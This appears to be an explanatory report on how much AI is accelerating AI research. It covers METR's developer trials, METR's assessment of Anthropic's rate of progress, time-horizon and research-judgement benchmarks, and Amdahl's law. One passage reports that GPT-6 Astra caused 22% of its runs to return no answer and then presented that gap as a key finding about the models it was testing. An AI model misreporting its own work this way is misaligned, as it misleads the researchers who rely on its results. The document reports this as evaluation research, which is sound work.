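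- **AI writes longer code.** In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers who could use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task.
- **People ask for things they would never have written by hand.** Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check.
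- **Coding with AI is fun,** so researchers may do more of it than the research needs.

AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. This guess leaves out any help AI gives with the other half of the job. Even a 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise the basic figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

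Anthropic's own evidence supports the point about work that people would otherwise have skipped. An earlier Anthropic study found that its staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had been putting them off and would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so four years of salary is a poor guide to their value.

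Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

A simpler approach is to ask people how much faster they work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic staff now informally put the gain from the company's internal models at about twelvefold, which, if literally true, would mean doing a year's worth of their old work every month.

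There is good reason to doubt such answers. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each one. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), as METR (2026) recounts. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, according to Kwa, and Anthropic's staff are not inexperienced. Even so, the developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

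METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include no effect, and METR does not trust the results. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove some people away too. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how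 long any one task had taken.

Most of these problems make the trial undercount the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found. But we can't infer from either trial how much AI helps a researcher at Anthropic in late 2026, because the participants worked on open-source software and used much older models. The first trial is still the best reason to be careful with the fourfold and twelvefold figures. Nobody has replaced them with better ones because, as the second trial showed, people won't give up AI for an experiment once it is useful enough.

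METR has also tried to improve the surveys themselves. In a survey of AI use in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person or team gets done. Somebody who uses AI to build a dashboard in a tenth of the time has gained a lot of speed, but may have added very little value if nobody needed the dashboard. Anthropic tried to address this by asking its staff about projects they would have worked on even without AI. That helps, but staff still have to imagine working without AI, and many of them have not worked that way for a long time.

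Survey answers can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. In its original review, METR (2026) had criticised the survey for its small sample, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and for counting one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

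### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the figures so far measure what goes into research or what individual people produce, whereas METR assessed how fast the models get better. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

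The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

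Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that somebody who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the pace. Adding the more recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump a much less plausible explanation, but outsiders can't test those models.

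METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share would mean AI alone raised it about 1.8-fold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident the acceleration didn't come simply from Anthropic training its models with more compute, because training compute did not grow fast enough to explain it. METR does think other causes probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

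The biggest weakness is that the public can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

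Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction as METR's estimate. In April 2026 it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Describing that as "not yet" a factor of 2 is accurate but misleading about how close it was.

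The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks its results show that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

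A doubling is far less than the twelvefold gain that staff report, but both could be right, because progress depends on compute as well as on how fast people work. The doubling also applies to well-specified tasks that tests can score, where AI has improved fastest. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. But the doubling happened when research was still far from fully automated, with people choosing the research questions and closely supervising most of the work.

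## How AI systems compare with human researchers in tests

People and AI work together on projects at AI companies, so it is hard to tell from company figures what AI could do alone. Tests give a cleaner comparison because agents and people attempt the same or similar tasks. Agents now beat skilled people at many research tasks that a computer can score. They do much worse when they must also work out what would count as a good answer.

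### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which dates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *k* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

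Assuming for simplicity that *k* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its success rate would be at least 80% only on tasks of four hours or less.

All these hours are the time a person would need for a task. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), one of the measure's inventors discusses what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may need much less time than that for the task, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work for that long.

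The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

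*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum essay, puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, slightly faster than Anthropic's figure of four months. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning and can no longer expand that training so quickly.

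METR may have trouble telling whether that happens, because it is running out of hard tasks. Most tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. The Time Horizon 1.1 update added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, but Mythos Preview was soon "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The formula shows why short tasks stop being useful. With *k* at 1 again, a model with a 32-hour horizon completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon completes 89%. METR would need many eight-hour tasks to tell the two apart, and a few broken, impossible tasks would be enough to hide the difference. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive because METR has to time people on many of them, and a 100-hour task takes one person two and a half working weeks.

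If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours in April to 64 hours by December. Clark mentions that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. METR couldn't have confirmed either number with the tasks it had in April. That month, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

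People also read too much into the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it online as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it covers only software engineering. That matters less for AI research than for law or medicine, since AI researchers spend so much of their time on code. The bigger problem is that METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a way to check the result. A model could have a time horizon of a month on such tasks and still be very bad at choosing a research project.

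### Research engineering

In late 2024, human experts could still beat the best AI agents when given a full working day. That November, METR published a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making chip code run faster. It included 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The agents found easy gains quickly, and the best of them scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

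METR later included RE-Bench's problems among the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so the human experts' narrow lead at eight hours is probably gone.

AI systems have also improved quickly on other tests from 2024. CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can get a published paper's code running on its data and answer questions about the output. According to Clark, the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of its creators declared it solved. MLE-Bench uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. In October 2024 the best system did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them, and by February 2026 this had risen to 64.4%.

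Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. The average speed-up was 2.9-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5 that November, 30-fold for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic expects a skilled human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

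Claude's 52-fold speed-up doesn't make it 13 times better than a person who achieves a fourfold one, because speed-ups multiply. Three fourfold speed-ups in a row would make the code 64 times faster, so 52-fold is slightly less than three of them. A person with a week might get a good part of the way there, although later gains are usually harder to find. Anthropic's human figure is the time to reach a modest target, so we can't tell from it where a person would get stuck.

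AI agents can also achieve large speed-ups without a clever idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum essay on what kinds of improvement AI finds, notes that several optimisation benchmarks describe agents' gains as shallow. In the AlgoTune benchmark, an agent achieved one of the largest speed-ups, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python code with calls to a fast numerical library. The essay also compares contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two contributions from AI gave speed-ups of about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights that human researchers devised, gave 21%.

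In 2026, however, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline in the same contest by running a large automated search over training set-ups. Agents may not need many deep ideas if they can try thousands of shallow ones, as long as each attempt takes little compute and a computer can tell which ones worked.

### Training other models

PostTrainBench is closer to the work AI companies do. Each agent gets a small language model that has only been pre-trained, and has a fixed amount of time to train it further to score as high as possible on one benchmark in an area such as mathematics, coding or health. The test uses four small models and seven benchmarks. The human baseline is the finished version of each model that its developer released.

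As of April 2026, the top agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 25% and 28%, while the developers' versions scored 51%. Clark says the agents achieved about half of the improvement that people achieve.

The comparison is not quite fair to either side. The developers had far more time and compute than the agents, but they had to make a model that was good at everything, while each agent had to improve only one score. The result is also eight months old, and models have improved a lot since. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with this stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, OpenAI's description of the model and its tests, doesn't mention this.

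In a harder test called InnovationEval, Epoch AI examined whether agents can come up with a new training method. It picked a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked agents to find any method of their own that would give as large an improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports that the best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain, even though the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

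This is only one paper, and a publishable method is a demanding standard that most human ideas also fail to meet. But the agents did have a score to improve, and it didn't help them much. A score seems to help most when many small changes each raise it a little, so that an agent can see it is on the right track, and less when the only big gain comes from an untried idea.

### The weak-to-strong study

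In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents beat human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study this now by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They train the strong model on the weak model's answers, many of which are wrong. The strong model might learn to do the task properly or just to copy the mistakes.

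The score for this has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Researchers measure how much of the gap between them a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's answers has recovered half of the gap.

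Two human researchers worked on this for about a week and recovered roughly 23%, which would be a score of 64.6% in the made-up example. The Claude agents recovered 97%, or 79.4% in the example. They proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. This took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute, or around $22 per agent-hour. Two people working normal hours put in about 80 hours a week, so the agents had roughly ten times as long.

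People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and Clark adds that a researcher gave the agents their initial research directions. More seriously, Anthropic found that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. Agents that try many variations against one score are likely to find some that work only for those models and data. Good human researchers worry about this because a method that works only in the original experiment is of little use. The agents clearly outscored two capable people, but it is much less clear that they solved the problem.

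### Papers written by AI

Another way to test AI is to have it write a whole paper and submit it to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote it. The Japanese company Sakana did this with its system AI Scientist-v2, which generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes up the results. The system produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Another company, Intology, reports that a language-technology conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main programme, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

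Passing peer review is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it seems. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and reviewers at AI conferences are often inexperienced or don't know the subject well. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested their process by having two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company that uses AI to write papers cheaply can also submit many and announce only the successes, though Sakana did disclose its success rate, which was one in three.

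### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the research question from a good paper that wasn't public yet, then had the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

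The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate allowance for chips, its own computer and full web access.

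Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. David Africa, one of the graders, called the choices of experiment and method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no internal signal works.

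The agents surveyed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers, so engineering did not cause the failure. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders said that the agents' first ideas were similar to their own.

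But the agents started with the most ambitious of those ideas, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was poor. They did the same with each subsequent idea until they were left with the weakest. The agent on the personas question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this habit in trial runs and set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, but they let a second agent waive it if the exploration looked sufficient.

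The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have rethought the experiments. By the end, both papers were so full of qualifications that the graders found them hard to read. Both also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected without review.

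Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found no faked or hidden results. At one point, a new experiment seemed to overturn an agent's negative finding on tables, which would have made the paper much more exciting. The agent rechecked its statistics and found a mistake.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had six days, much less than the months the human authors took, but the time limit is a poor explanation for their results because they stopped with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their model budget.

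GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, was tested on one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways as the first model. Both models are now out of date, and the newest ones may not do as badly.

### Debugging and everyday research work

There is some evidence on newer models, though none of it repeats the same test. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of the research-debugging tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. Experienced human researchers can complete these tasks, although they need hours or days. The failures suggest that AI can't yet do everything with a checkable answer, since a bug fix can be checked, but GPT-6 may have failed only a few of the tasks. Debugging may be harder for an agent than speeding up a program because it gets little feedback on a hard bug until it finds the right explanation, whereas it can measure a program's speed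 after every change.

In October, Epoch AI tested six of the newest models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task with a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

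The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that took judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. A human researcher might make the same mistake, but most would suspect a problem when a fifth of the runs gave no answer.

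*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a trial of six models, including the two then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build leading models, and a cluttered chart is weak evidence about whether an agent could improve a training method. The average also understates progress a little, because Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the October trial on the grounds that Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try. If Epoch AI removes each task that AI masters, the score can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

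### Why AI does better when it has a score

Agents do best at work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work to train them on with reinforcement learning and the most convenient to use in benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark shows a real ability, but it is a poor guide to how well an agent would do on work that is hard to grade.

An agent with a score can also make up for poor judgement by making more attempts. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents could try many bad ideas because they could use the score to decide which ones to keep. The agents in the shadow evaluations had nothing as reliable, and they gave up on a good idea after one discouraging result on a small dataset.

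The gap might close if AI could grade open-ended research well enough for its grades to be used in training. Kirgis and colleagues found some sign that it could, since the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. But the reviewers listed serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers would have to test the AI reviewers on good papers too, to see whether they can tell the difference.

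## Research judgement and the work left to people

The best practical case against full automation is that even if AI can write the code and run the experiments, people still have to decide what is worth trying and which results to believe, and research can go no faster than they decide. Researchers call this skill research judgement, or taste. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 15 of whom distinguished it from carrying out research and often expected it to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while a model mostly learns what is typical. Two participants thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

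This is about right as a description of 2026. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR studied agents inside four leading developers early in the year and saw no sign that these companies were leaving their research agendas or budgets to AI. In October, METR thought that AI at Anthropic still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though a summary by Globaia adds that researchers there describe "signs of life". Whether people keep this part of the job depends on how fast AI's judgement improves, which several groups have now tried to measure.

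### Anthropic's next-step study

Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher took a direction that led the work astray for a while. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

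Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A decent chess player shown only grandmasters' blunders would often find a better move, but would still lose to the grandmasters. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

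Suppose every decision in a session belonged to one of these two groups, and a share *q* of them were detours. The model's overall win rate would be

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

which is above 50% only if *q* is above 0.68. Researchers would have to go astray at more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model came out ahead. (The 20% covers several models, so Mythos Preview may do a bit better than this.)

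Using Claude as the judge adds another problem. On the detours, the judge compares a path already known to have gone badly with one that nobody tried, which can make the untried path look better. On the strong moves, hindsight favours the researcher instead. The true win rates are probably less extreme than 64% and 20%. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, although the 20% figure rules out a judge that always prefers Claude. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since hindsight should help both models about equally. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

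### Predicting which ideas will work

Some research judgements can be checked against experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past pairs, with a tool for finding earlier papers, was right on 77% of newer pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading models at the time without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing.

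Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs of ideas to 25 human experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have raised the human score only to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and would presumably do better with a week. But they were judging ideas in their own field, and together they did no better than chance, so AI may not need very good judgement to match them.

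Teaching the skill also seems to take little compute. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model that scored 77.1% on a similar test, where GPT-5 without special training scored 61.1%. Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used such predictions to rank an agent's candidate experiments before any ran, so that a fixed amount of chip time goes to the most promising.

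AI does worse on judgements that a benchmark can't score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Most models scored close to chance.

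Agreement between the researchers themselves was also low, at 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by keeping only confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores were far apart. An ordinary pair of proposals may have no agreed answer for a model to learn. Since the test measures agreement with people, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

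### Designing experiments

The most direct comparison with people is from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. The model under test never writes code. It describes an experiment in words, a second agent writes and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to do next. In one sample task, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of five billion in nine languages. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time each needed to reach a given score:

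$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the best expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same result in less than half the chip time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before then it doubled every fourteen months.

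The quality of the final results has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because gains on these tasks get harder to find. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better throughout can reach the same score in half the time. The multiplier is useful for estimating how much research a company can do with its chips, but it exaggerates how much better the model's ideas are.

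Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. About 72% of those combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for anyone to invent much.

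The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts might also have done worse, since they never tried this version.

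### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives every researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems, which is the part of judgement that sceptics care about most. Kanke came closer to testing this by giving six recent models seven new papers and asking them to propose small follow-up experiments. Other agents ran all 415 proposals, and AI judges rated the results. The judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

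The agents were not very good at choosing among their own proposals. Each agent ranked its five experiments before they ran, and its top choice was the one the judges valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. No people took part, so we don't know whether human researchers would rank their own ideas better.

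*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered the topics and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the specific approaches. Because this comparison would penalise a brilliant idea that no human had, experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them. They thought least of the ones that no human paper resembled.

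Models may also share their mistakes. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models chose between the next step that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative. Different models sometimes disagreed with the authors in the same way. If a company ran a million copies of one model, all of them might neglect the same good idea.

Anthropic suggests that research taste could be another thing that AI fails at for a while and then gets good at, as happened with explaining jokes. That is plausible for designing experiments, where AI is improving quickly, but it is more of a guess for choosing problems, because success takes longer to show and is harder to score, so there is less to train on.

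### Amdahl's law

Suppose people do keep the choice of problems. How much this would slow research down depends on how much of the work it is. A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the answer in the simplest case:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes 90% of the work 50 times faster, the whole job goes

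$$\frac{1}{0.10 + 0.90/50} \approx 8.5$$

times faster. With 99% of the work it goes about 34 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not push these figures above 10 and 100, because the untouched part still takes as long as it ever did.

Once most of the work is fast, speeding up that part further hardly helps. In the 90% case, going from 50 to 100 times faster raises the overall speedup only from 8.5 to 9.2 times. Making the human part twice as fast instead raises it to 14.7. Modest help with judgement can therefore speed up research more than another large gain in coding, so a company would have strong reason to train AI to provide it.

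Both sceptics and believers cite this formula, since it caps the gain from automation but the cap can be high. If setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time, handing over everything else to AI lets each of them do up to 20 times as much. Anthropic similarly argues that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste.

But the formula assumes that the job keeps the same steps in the same proportions, and that the steps can't overlap or replace one another. A company can change all of that. If it has enough chips, it can test ten ideas instead of having a person spend a week choosing one. It can let agents do other work while a decision is pending. It can also automate the bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, so an automated reviewer now reads every change first. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer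 would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup if *f* counts only the work that AI leads, because AI also speeds up work that people lead. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development. An *f* of 0.26 would cap the speedup at 1.35, yet METR thinks progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

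Reorganising has limits too. Testing each idea takes compute, and OpenAI expects that both compute and the tasks hardest to automate will matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Some decisions also have to be made in sequence, since nobody can sensibly choose the next big training run before seeing the results of the last one.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

People disagree about how much faster AI improves when its researchers work faster. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or around fortyfold. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thinks about fivefold would be enough.

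Greenblatt uses "fivefold" to describe "serial labour acceleration". AI gives a company a fivefold acceleration if the company would be equally happy with no AI but with everyone doing everything five times faster, including thinking and meetings. This is much more valuable than doing this week's tasks five times faster, because people with AI take on tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview was only about 1.55.

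He then assumes that progress in algorithms depends on labour *L* and experimental compute *C*, both measured relative to today:

$$\text{algorithmic progress} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

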